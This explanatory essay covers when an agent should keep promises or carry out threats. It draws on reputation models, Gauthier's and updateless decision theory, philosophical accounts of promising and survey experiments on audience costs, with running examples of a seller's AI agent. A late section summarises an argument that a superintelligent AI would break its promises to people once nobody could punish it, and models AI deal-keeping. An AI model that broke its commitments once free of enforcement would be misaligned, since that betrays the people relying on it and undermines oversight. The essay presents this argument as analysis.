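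Milgrom and Roberts introduced the doubt differently. In any single market, their chain always loses by fighting, but competitors suspect that it might be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They worked out how many competitors would enter against a chain that fights every time. Suppose each competitor stays away once it sees at least a 25% chance of a fight. If competitors initially put the chance of such a rule at about one in a thousand, at most four will enter, however many markets there are. At one in a million, the limit is nine, so a chain willing to fight every entrant will seldom need to.

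Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a similar result can hold even when every competitor knows that the chain is ordinary but isn't sure that the others do. The chain might then fight one competitor to impress the others, and each competitor has to allow for this.

Patience still matters in Kreps and Wilson's model, where an ordinary chain with a low enough d gives in to the first competitor. With the seller's figures of 3 and 4, the threshold is again 3/7. Above it, the seller can gain by suspending early customers so that it is mistaken for a seller that always suspends. Its threat works because customers think it might suspend them without calculating whether it gains by doing so.

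Protecting a reputation costs more when the other side has one to protect too. Kreps and Wilson examined a chain that faces the same competitor repeatedly, with each unsure about the other. The competitor may keep entering to look tough while the chain keeps fighting for the same reason, and both lose money until one gives in. Milgrom and Roberts thought this closely resembled the price wars with Maxwell House that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States. A seller could face a similar contest with a large customer that wants its suppliers to know it never gives in to pressure.

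### When nobody is watching

Milgrom and Roberts expected reputations to develop wherever people are unsure about each other's motives and either deal with each other repeatedly or can observe each other's past dealings. They also expected a reputation to be worth more the more often its owner could use it. An agent that follows the second view should therefore be strict with its first customers and more lenient towards the end. It should also be stricter in public than in private. If one late customer will tell others how the seller responded and another will tell nobody, the agent should suspend the first and quietly tolerate the second. (Whether other people pay as much attention to past conduct as these models assume is another matter.)

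Customers can work this out too, so those who can pay late discreetly will do so, and buyers who think they are placing a supplier's last order will wonder whether the goods will arrive. A supplier that is about to close gains nothing by delivering at a cost of 13 if its buyer can neither sue nor warn anyone, even if the buyer has turned other suppliers away. On the second view, the supplier should break its promise, just as a seller with nobody watching and no future customers should tolerate the late payment and take the 6.

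## Third view: keep it because the policy was worth having

On the third view, the supplier that is about to close should deliver at a cost of 13, even though its buyer can't sue or warn anyone. It should ask which policy it would have wanted when the buyer was deciding whether to order. If a policy of always delivering was worth having then, the supplier should follow it now, whether or not anyone will ever know. This view depends on other people being able to tell beforehand, at least roughly, what kind of agent they are dealing with. It doesn't depend on reputation, though reputation may give the supplier a separate reason to deliver.

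### The hitchhiker and the toxin

The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is a hopeless liar, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The other driver can see this too, so the stranded man spends the night in the desert. A man who kept his promises even at a loss would have got home.

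*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with higher stakes and specific numbers. The agent will die without a ride, which is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, can't enforce payment, and judges with 99% accuracy whether a passenger is lying. Suppose she also misjudges honest passengers 1% of the time. An agent that will pay then loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000,000 in the rest, an average of $10,990. An agent that won't pay gets a free ride 1% of the time and otherwise dies, an average loss of $990,000. Because the ride is worth a thousand times the fare, being an agent that pays is better even if the driver is right only 50.03% of the time.

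The driver in the desert wants the money, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where nobody cares whether the agent follows through. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money arrives hours before the time for drinking. The person may then change their mind and keep the money. The contract forbids hypnosis and side bets like the one Schelling's house buyer made.

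Most people would accept a day's illness for $1,000,000. But by the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking the toxin can only make the person ill. Anyone who sees this at midnight will find it hard to intend to drink. Kavka argues that intentions rest on reasons for acting, and this person has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He compares this with belief, since people can't believe something just because it would be useful.

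Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, disagreed and thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He argued that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in one's mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin, if the donor accepted this as proof of intention. Deciding to drink the toxin earns the same money without the unpleasant night.

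The suspension threat is more like the toxin than the taxi fare, since carrying it out benefits neither side.

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen called sticking with a plan in cases like these "resolute choice." He contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which a person foresees that they would abandon a plan and so never adopts it. A resolute person adopts the best plan and carries it out. The online essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes resolute choice as the view that following through on a plan can be rational even when the plan has become harmful at that point.

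### Better than never having committed

Gauthier's own account starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. If the neighbour can tell this, they both harvest alone.

Gauthier concluded that the farmer was reasoning badly. He argued that people should judge a way of reasoning by all its effects, including the offers it lets them make sincerely. A farmer whose reasoning would lead him to return the help can honestly promise to do so, and he gets his crops in.

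This doesn't mean keeping every promise. Gauthier's test, as summarised by MacIntosh (2022), is whether the agent expects following through to leave it better off than if it had never committed itself. If someone promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting an important job interview, Gauthier thinks they may skip the meeting. But someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, if having the object at that price is better than having made no offer.

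Suppose the buyer pays 10 in advance and the supplier's cost then rises to 9. The supplier would keep 10 by walking away and 1 by delivering. If it faces no penalties, a supplier that follows the first view walks away. A supplier that follows Gauthier's view delivers, because 1 is still more than the 0 it would have had without the deal. The table applies his test to this and the other cases.

| Commitment that falls due | Agent gets by following through | Agent gets if it never committed | Gauthier's test |
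|---|---|---|---|
| Supply at a cost of 9, price paid in advance | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| Supply at a cost of 13 | −3 | 0 | Back down |
| Supply at a cost of 13, with an extra fee of 4 paid in advance | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| Supply at a cost of 18, with the same fee | −4 | 0 | Back down |
| Suspend a late customer | 3 | 6 | Back down |

The fee of 4 has to be added to the price of 10. If it were only an advance on the price, the supplier would still end up 3 worse off than if it had never promised. The test is weaker than the efficient-breach rule when applied to single promises, because under that rule a supplier delivers at a cost of 13 even without a fee.

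Threats almost always fail the test, because the agent is threatening to do something it would prefer not to do. In Gauthier's example, a farmer who shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour threatens to stop maintaining it if the neighbour stops. If the neighbour stops anyway, the farmer would rather maintain the lane alone than let it fall apart. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he won't carry it out. Since he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat.

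Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in the 1980s and admitted that this result was somewhat embarrassing. The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose a farmer who gets help and returns it has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0, while working alone brings him 5. Promising to return the help is worth 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so on this test he backs out. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help, 0 if he doesn't and 9 if she never helps him. She can expect only 8 from helping, so she refuses, and both do worse on average than if he always returned the help.

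Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose by retaliating in one case and still be better off than without the policy. If a share q of customers pay on time because of the suspension threat, the seller averages 10q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 7q. Without the threat it gets 6, so the policy is worth having when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. (The minimum weight on future dealings under the second view was also 3/7, because both calculations set a loss of 3 against a gain of 4, but this view doesn't require customers to learn from what happened to others.) A policy of always delivering also passes the test, since it averages 3.3 per deal when costs have a one in ten chance of rising to 13.

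Gauthier's agent applies the test when a commitment falls due, so its luck up to that point matters. Suppose a supplier's costs have a one in ten chance of rising to 18 on any order, and they rise on its first. It loses 8 by delivering, and each later order is worth 2.8 on average. The supplier should deliver if it expects at least three more orders, which are worth 8.4 in total. If it expects only two, the policy as a whole would leave it 2.4 worse off than having no policy. A supplier on its last order can count its past profits instead.

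Gauthier also ruled out what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent if they failed. Suppose a threat works 999 times in 1,000, and the agent gains 4 when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails. The threat is worth about 3 on average. But one failure cancels the gains from 250 successes, so an agent that expects to make only a few dozen such threats wouldn't carry one out. Gauthier thought such an agent therefore couldn't sincerely make them.

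### Choosing the plan before anything happens

Other versions of the third view judge a policy only by how good it looked at the start. The best known is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Dai considered an AI's decision algorithm that takes as input everything the AI remembers and observes. Dai proposed that the algorithm should consider every process that runs it or depends on what it would return, and choose the output with the best results overall.

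In the formal version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives, the algorithm compares complete plans before it looks at any input. A plan f specifies what to do for every possible input, and its expected value is

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f,E) is the weight that the algorithm gives to each history under the plan, and U(E) is how good that history is. The algorithm finds the best plan and then does whatever that plan specifies for the input it receives.

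In Dai's example, counterfactual mugging, an AI has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. If prediction is perfect, an AI that plans to pay ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that plans to refuse always has $100. An updateless AI therefore hands over its $100 on heads, even though the coin has already landed and it will never get the $10,000. By Gauthier's test, it should keep the money, because paying leaves it worse off than if it had never planned to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, another name for time inconsistency.

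Functional decision theory usually leads to the same choices. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one correctly giving a different answer, we should imagine the other giving it too.

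A good predictor is like the second calculator, because she predicts by working out what the agent's decision procedure would produce. If the agent at the cash machine imagines refusing to pay, it should also imagine that the driver foresaw this and left it in the desert, so it pays. It acts as it would have bound itself to act, even if it never made a vow or thought about the situation before. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for working out which things depend on a decision procedure in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

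These theories disagree most seriously about apocalyptic threats. If the threat worth 3 on average was part of the best plan and it fails, an updateless agent carries it out and loses 1,000, whereas Gauthier's agent backs down. An updateless plan can include conditions, such as suspending late customers unless more than half of them pay late. But the agent can't abandon a plan because of a bad result that the plan already allowed for.

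### What a past benefit can justify

Critics object that following through can't change the past benefit that is supposed to justify it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The second man trains himself to ignore threats, which saves his life. Later, just as a rescue party lands on the beach, the first man carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Since ignoring threats has already saved the second man's life, Gauthier's reasoning seems to imply that he should refuse and die.

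Parfit thought this absurd. The man keeps the benefit of having been saved whatever he does with the coconut. Parfit made the same point about someone who carries out a failed deterrent threat because her policy depended on her willingness to do it, asking "But why should she remain faithful now?" (He was answering earlier versions of Gauthier's view, which concerned dispositions, but the objection applies to the 1994 version too.)

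Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy needs only the disposition, and the actions are unwelcome side effects. In the toxin puzzle, a person earns the $1,000,000 by intending to drink the toxin, whether or not they drink it. *On the Rationalist*, a philosophy paper on the puzzle, similarly argues that a rational intention doesn't make the act rational, and that an intention is not a promise to oneself that one must keep.

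Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent would gladly bind itself in advance to pay the driver. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had, which saves the trouble of binding oneself. They find it odd for a theory of rational choice to advise people to stop using that theory.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper, was unconvinced. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses an agent that can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another. A predictor filled the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Agents who leave it usually get rich, but Schwarz thinks the rational choice is still to take both, which is certain to bring $1,000 more. In his view, some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards what agents do, however they reason,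 and that any agent can get the million by predictably leaving the $1,000.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells a harder case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box. It can safely take the right-hand box, but would then have to do a few hours' cleaning. A predictor who is now dead put the bomb there because he expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, and his predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to functional decision theory, the agent should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb. That is a good argument for having had the policy, but it is hard to accept as advice to an agent that can already see the bomb.

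Parfit seems right that a useful policy can require an irrational act. But this matters less to a principal setting up an AI agent than to a person deciding what to do at the cash machine. Parfit agrees that people should make themselves trustworthy if that will benefit them, and the principal makes this kind of choice when it configures the agent, before any customer has decided what to do. The *Reframing* essay similarly treats the whole theory as advice about commitments, with little change to what agents should do. The objection returns if the principal can reconfigure the agent later, since it will want to do so as soon as a commitment becomes costly.

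A real agent should also doubt its estimates when something very unlikely happens. Suppose the seller expected 90% of customers to pay on time, each deciding independently, but the first five all paid late. If the estimate were right, the chance of this would have been one in 100,000. The estimate was almost certainly wrong, and the policy of suspending late customers may never have been worth having.

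### How well others must see it

A policy of following through brings no benefit if other people would have treated a bluffer the same way. Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and break promises whenever that was advantageous. In his earlier work, Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, see their real intentions.

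Let r be the share of customers who would pay on time if the seller were bluffing. A bluffing seller averages 10r + 6(1 − r), or 6 + 4r, while one that really suspends late customers averages 3 + 7q. Suspending is better when q is greater than (3 + 4r)/7. If nobody believes a bluffer, the threshold is 3/7, as before. If half the customers would pay a bluffer on time, it rises to 5/7. If customers can't tell a bluffer from a seller that really suspends, q equals r and bluffing is better unless every customer pays on time.

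But the other party doesn't have to be a very good judge. Suppose a buyer has probability *a* of guessing correctly whether a supplier would deliver at a loss, and orders only if it thinks the supplier would. With a one-in-ten chance of costs rising to 13, a supplier that always delivers earns 3.3*a* on average, and one that would walk away earns 3.6(1 − *a*). Always delivering earns more when *a* is above about 52%. If costs could rise to 18 instead, the buyer would have to be right more than about 56% of the time for always delivering to earn more.

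For the suspension threat, suppose customers pay on time only if they think the seller would really suspend them. They would have to predict the seller's response correctly about 64% of the time for carrying out the threat to be the better policy. So on these figures, the other side must predict more accurately for a policy of carrying out threats to be worthwhile than for a policy of keeping promises.

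### Refusing to give in

The people an agent threatens can have policies too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

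Once the program is running, a victim who considers only future consequences will pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly leaves them alone. If she sometimes blackmails refusers by mistake, refusing is still the better policy as long as she does so less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for people who pay. A refuser who does receive the demand must still refuse and lose $1,000,000.

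The seller's customers could reason the same way. Suppose that paying late is worth 1 to a customer and losing the service would be a loss of 8. A policy of paying late whatever the seller threatens is worthwhile if the seller suspends them for it less than one time in eight. A seller that recognises such customers does better to leave them alone. If there are enough of them, q falls below 3/7 and the threat isn't worth making.

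Gauthier accepted much of this. He thought a policy of resisting threats might be the rational response to someone who makes them, and that threats might never be rational among fully rational people. On his account, a policy of threatening makes most sense against people who are less than fully rational. That still leaves many targets, because plenty of customers will just weigh paying on time against losing the service. But if two agents both follow the third view, one could commit to suspending late payers and the other to paying late. The theory doesn't settle which should give way, and each may try to commit first.

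Promises don't give people the same reason to resist. A blackmail victim wants the blackmailer to believe that demands won't work, whereas the hitchhiker and the driver both gain if the driver can correctly predict that the hitchhiker will pay.

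## Fourth view: promises bind and threats do not

On the fourth view, an agent should ask whom it would wrong by backing down. If the supplier doesn't deliver, it wrongs the buyer, who was entitled to count on the goods. But the seller seems to wrong no one by tolerating a late payment.

### Who can let the agent off

People owe most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm, to everyone equally, but they owe a promised act only to the person they promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that this person gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in that matter. So only the buyer can release the supplier from its promise.

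The target of a threat has no such authority. Norris (2022), in *On the Ontology of Promises and Promissory Obligations*, argues that someone who makes a legitimate threat may carry it out but has no moral duty to. For example, a parent who threatens to punish a child for misbehaving can let the misbehaviour go. But Norris also describes experiments in which people took threats like this to include a promise not to punish a child who behaves. Norris thinks that if a threat creates any obligation, it is the obligation to keep this promise. So if a seller threatens to suspend customers who pay late, a customer who pays on time has a claim to continued service, and the seller breaks its word if its agent suspends that customer by mistake.

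Whether an announcement binds also depends on its wording. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) imagines someone who tells the organiser of a coach trip that they will probably come to a demonstration. They must be sincere, have good grounds for the prediction, and warn the organiser if they change their mind. But they don't have to go, whereas a promise would have obliged them to. People can even announce a firm decision and add "but I'm not promising". A supplier's agent could tell a buyer that it intends to hold its price at 10 but doesn't promise to. If costs then rise, it must warn the buyer promptly, but it doesn't have to sell at 10.

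### Why a promise binds

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) distinguishes accounts based on the rules of a social practice from accounts on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

David Hume gave an early practice account in the eighteenth century. He thought promises would make no sense without a human convention. In his account, people notice that everyone gains when agreements hold. Their first reason to keep their word is self-interest, because someone who breaks it may never be trusted again. A moral feeling about promises develops later, with help from education and politicians, and becomes a second reason.

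In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based the obligation to keep promises on fairness. He argued that anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a just practice must do their part under its rules. The rule of promising is that a person who says "I promise to do X" must do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. A supplier that wins orders with promises it then breaks is free-riding on everyone who keeps theirs.

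Scanlon objected that practice accounts imply that a promise-breaker harms everyone who relies on the practice, when the main victim seems to be the person who received the promise. His alternative, Principle F, applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be assured of this, aims to provide that assurance, and has good reason to think that B now has it. Both must also know these facts and know that the other knows them. A is then obliged to do what B expects unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification.

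A's promise to B can bind even if B loses nothing by relying on it. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) discuss an example of Scanlon's in which a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have acted the same way without the promise, but breaking it would still wrong him.

Principle F also explains why threats do not bind. The seller wants customers to expect suspension if they pay late, but the customers don't want to be assured of it, so the principle gives them no claim to be suspended. Critics have objected that theories based on expectations provide no way to distinguish promises from threats and warnings, but the requirement that the recipient want the assurance seems to answer this in most cases.

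Scanlon's account has more trouble with promises that nobody believes. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep them. If the obligation depends on the expectation, the pal seems to have no obligation. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, similarly objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. An AI agent with a record of breaking promises would be in the pal's position, and it would be perverse if that record freed it from its promises.

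Liberman (2020) argues that all the most popular theories struggle to explain why a promise has any moral force in marginal cases. The supplier that is about to close is an awkward case for Hume, because it has no self-interested reason to deliver and only the moral feeling is left to motivate it.

### When keeping the promise costs more than expected

A loss alone is not an excuse on any of these accounts. The buyer wanted a fixed price partly because costs might rise, so the promise was meant to cover events like a rise to 13. On Hume's account, the supplier usually stands to lose more in future trade than the 3 it would save by breaking the promise. Under Rawls's rule, the supplier must deliver unless an excusing condition applies, though he said little about what those conditions are. Under Principle F, it needs the buyer's consent or a special justification not to deliver.

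In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) suggests that a promise rules out some reasons for backing down but not others. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend shouldn't consider a more attractive invitation, but they should consider a serious injury. A cost of 13 or 18 seems more like the invitation, while a cost that would bankrupt the supplier seems more like the injury.

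What the parties agreed or took for granted also matters. Shavell (2009) gives the example of a seller who has contracted to clear snow and then has his equipment stolen. If the contract excuses him, he has no moral duty to clear the snow, but under a different contract he might have to rent equipment and do it anyway. Some exceptions are unstated. *A Conditional Intent to Perform* discusses a planned purchase of a neighbouring plot of land, which neither side would have expected to go ahead after a flood destroyed the plot, or even after its price suddenly jumped, though the buyer might still be liable in the second case. An agent can avoid many of these arguments by promising less, for example to deliver at a price of 10 unless its costs exceed 15.

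Without such a clause, compensation may not be enough. Under efficient breach, when the supplier's cost reaches 18, it keeps the goods and pays the buyer 5. Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), objects that paying the financial equivalent doesn't keep a promise unless the other party consents. She accepts payment as a substitute when performance has become impossible or very difficult. She thinks American contract law wrongly puts a price on breaking a promise, because courts usually order payment and seldom punish the breach. The law also expects disappointed buyers to look for another supplier, which she thinks whoever broke the promise should usually do. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply to Shiffrin, disputes her claim that the usual award of damages departs from the morality of promising.

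Requiring consent mostly affects who gains when the supplier doesn't deliver. These are the payoffs at a cost of 18:

| What the supplier does | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers | −8 | 5 |
| Pays 5 without asking | −5 | 5 |
| Pays 6.5 for a release | −6.5 | 6.5 |

Any payment between 5 and 8 leaves both parties better off than delivery would. If delivery costs 13, the supplier would pay at most 3 to be released and the buyer would want at least 5, so the supplier delivers, as it would under efficient breach.

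If the supplier's agent asks for consent, it also doesn't have to estimate the buyer's loss. But a buyer who knows that delivery would cost the supplier 8 can demand nearly that much for a release, and negotiating a release for every small order would be tedious. The parties could instead agree from the start that the supplier will either deliver or pay 5. Paying would then keep the promise, so Shiffrin's objection wouldn't apply.

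### Force, fraud and promises to do harm

Chwang argues that a promise made under coercion adds no moral reason to do what was promised. In his example, the mugger is about to leave the country for good, so the victim faces no further threat and only the promise could give him a reason to pay. Rawls's account and Principle F have the same result, because both require the promisor to act voluntarily. Hume's account presumably does too, since a practice of honouring such promises would mostly benefit muggers.

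Fraud is less straightforward. Suppose a buyer gets a price of 10 by inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier. The supplier's promise was still voluntary and deliberate. But a practice of promising that protected liars would hardly be useful or fair, so Hume and Rawls have grounds for an exception. Under Principle F, the lie also looks like a special justification for backing out.

Owens also considers a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing it is a rehearsal. Owens thinks the man has promised nothing, because a promise requires an intention to take on an obligation. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah thought it was enough to act in a way that others could reasonably take as showing that intention. Atiyah's test would be easier to apply to an AI agent, because nobody would have to establish what, if anything, the agent intended.

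Some promises can't be kept without harming someone else. Owens's main example is a promise to drive the getaway car in a bank robbery. Rawls could say that a practice requiring people to keep such promises would be unjust, and Scanlon could treat the harm as a special justification for breaking them. On Hume's account, moral feeling supports promises largely because they serve the public interest, which a promise to help rob a bank doesn't do.

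Philosophers disagree about whether such a promise binds at all. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought nobody could be bound to do something unlawful in itself. Shiffrin agrees that inherently immoral promises are invalid, but thinks the driver does wrong by pretending to take on an obligation. Owens thinks the promise can bind even though keeping it would be wrong. As evidence, he points out that the driver would have reason to be relieved if the other robbers released him before the raid.

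Owens's view is more persuasive when the people promised something are innocent. Suppose someone promises a scarce drug to one group of patients, then learns that it would save more lives elsewhere. Owens thinks the promiser may be right to send it elsewhere, but still wrongs the first group and has reason to ask for their forgiveness. Similarly, a supplier that cancels an order because the goods turned out to be dangerous to the public should still apologise to the buyer and try to make up for the loss.

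### Threats that other people rely on

The contrast between threats and promises is less clear when a threat protects someone. Suppose one customer has been harassing another on the seller's service. The seller's agent tells him that it will suspend his account if he contacts her again. It also tells her, because she wants to know that she can safely stay. If he contacts her again, Principle F requires the seller to suspend him, even at a cost of 3, unless she agrees otherwise. The seller owes this to her, so the harasser can't release the seller from it. If she had only overheard the threat, the seller would have promised her nothing. But Owens thinks speakers have responsibilities even to people who overhear them and rely on what they say, so the seller should at least warn her before backing down.

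Backing down from a deterrent threat can also lead to later harm. If the seller tolerates one late payment, other customers may start paying late, at a cost of 4 each. On the fourth view, the seller may suspend the first customer to prevent this, but it has no duty to.

The problem is more serious if carrying out the threat would be wrong. According to *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 2022), a military commander may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation even though carrying out the threat would ordinarily be impermissible. If he backs down, the enemy may attack again and kill more people. Those people have a claim to protection, but they would have it even if he had never made the threat, and it doesn't obviously entitle him to retaliate disproportionately. This reasoning seems right, but an enemy who knows the commander accepts it would probably not be deterred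 by his threat.

Being free to back down from a threat doesn't make an agent free to bluff. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff threatening harm is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source. Gauthier argued that an agent can't sincerely threaten to do something it knows it won't do. The freedom to back down is therefore useful mainly when something unexpected happens, such as a customer missing a payment because they were in hospital.

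### Would an AI keep a promise that nobody could enforce?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain people who have no fear of punishment. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* makes a similar argument about a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The essay is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In its scenario, people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises them a share of the universe's resources. Once it is powerful enough, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, so it has no practical reason to keep its word.

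The essay also argues that the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake. Humans benefit from a reputation for honesty, and an instinctive dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at stake. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its results, and the authors doubt that this would produce the same instinct. Even if training did produce some preference about promises, they expect that preference to become strange and unhelpful in a superintelligence.

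Hume gives some reason to doubt this argument. He thought people learned to value promises largely through social practice and education, and an AI trained on human writing might learn some of the same norms. But human honour is not very reliable either. The essay gives the example of European colonisers, who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

A simple model of deals between people and AIs gives learned norms a weight of their own. It was designed for deals in which people promise to reward an AI for behaving safely and usefully. The probability that the AI keeps its side is

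P(keep) = 1/(1 + exp(−Λ − βΔ)).

Here Δ is the change in the AI's chance of achieving its goals if it keeps the deal instead of breaking it, and β is how strongly it pursues those goals. Λ is the pull towards keeping the deal that comes from human habits and moral principles learned in training. The model assumes that Λ grows as the human side of the deal becomes more credible, but only experiments could show by how much.

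Suppose nobody can punish the AI and keeping the deal would reduce its chance of achieving its goals by 40 percentage points, so Δ = −0.4. Let Λ = 2. If β is 1, the AI keeps the deal 83% of the time. If β is 5, it does so half the time, and if β is 20, about once in 400 times.

So the model doesn't contradict the essay's prediction about an AI that pursues its goals hard enough. The disagreement is about whether learned norms survive as an AI becomes more capable. The model treats Λ as separate from β, so making the AI pursue its goals harder doesn't weaken the norms themselves. The essay accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honourable people, but predicts that this will break down in a superintelligence. It compares the mature AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four.

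Even an AI that would keep its promise has to convince people of this. The essay compares the problem to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work, and a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad has only the salesman's word for it. In the authors' own research, programs that could read each other's code managed to cooperate by proving that the other would cooperate too. People can't examine an AI in this way and work out what a superintelligence that grew from it would do. (The authors still think people should keep their own promises to AIs, whether or not the AIs are conscious.)

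A buyer dealing with an ordinary commercial agent depends less on the AI's motives, because the buyer's claim is against the seller on whose behalf the agent made the promise. A court can make the seller pay even if the agent faces no penalty.

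## Do audiences punish backing down?

The second view holds only if audiences punish an agent for backing down. Historical cases are poor evidence of this, because leaders who expect a harsh reaction to backing down will usually avoid making threats. Political scientists have therefore relied heavily on survey experiments, in which they describe an invented crisis to members of the public, randomly vary what the leader says and does, and ask people whether they approve.

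*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) sets out three guesses from the earlier literature about how people react when a leader backs down. They might disapprove. They might not care, either because they think bluffing can be sensible or because they judge only how the crisis ended. Or they might give the leader some credit for trying before giving way.

### The price of an empty threat

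The first direct test came from Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. A nationally representative sample of 1,127 US adults read online that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half then read that the American president stayed out of it. The other half read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. In both stories the invader took over its neighbour, so the two groups were judging the same outcome. (Tomz also randomised the invader's strength, motives and political system, and whether the invasion affected American safety and prosperity, so that no single detail would drive the result.)

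Disapproval was 33% when the president stayed out and 49% when the president made an empty threat, a difference of 16 points (95% interval, 10 to 22). With an added sample, Tomz found that backing down raised disapproval by 16 to 32 points, depending on the level of escalation. The increase was no larger after a display of force than after a verbal threat alone, but it was larger once fighting had begun.

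In Fearon's model, leaders increase the political penalty for backing down step by step before anyone fights. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that leaders can do this with words alone. In their two survey experiments, presidents lost less approval for abandoning a vague threat than for abandoning a specific one. They cite George H. W. Bush's declaration that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" as a real example of a vague threat, and John F. Kennedy's announcement that the navy would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba as a specific one. A seller's agent can also choose how specific to be. It would presumably lose less by abandoning a warning that late payment "may affect your account" than one naming the day on which service will stop, but the vaguer warning would also worry fewer customers.

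A penalty can hold leaders to their threats only if they expect it. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave British members of parliament almost the same story and asked how voters would react. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister stayed out. The groups were small, and the 44-point difference has an interval of 19 to 66, but politicians do expect a penalty. They may overestimate it, since just under half of the American sample disapproved of the empty threat.

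The same interviews give little support to Fearon's conclusion that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly. When asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power by backing down, 46% of the MPs chose the democratic leader, 32% the dictator, and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that dictators have nobody to share the blame with and rely on looking strong.

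### Once the threat has failed

Tomz compared backing down with never having made a threat. That is the right comparison for a leader deciding whether to make one. But a leader whose threat has failed has to choose between backing down and following through. If voters dislike a war more than a broken threat, the leader will back down despite the audience cost.

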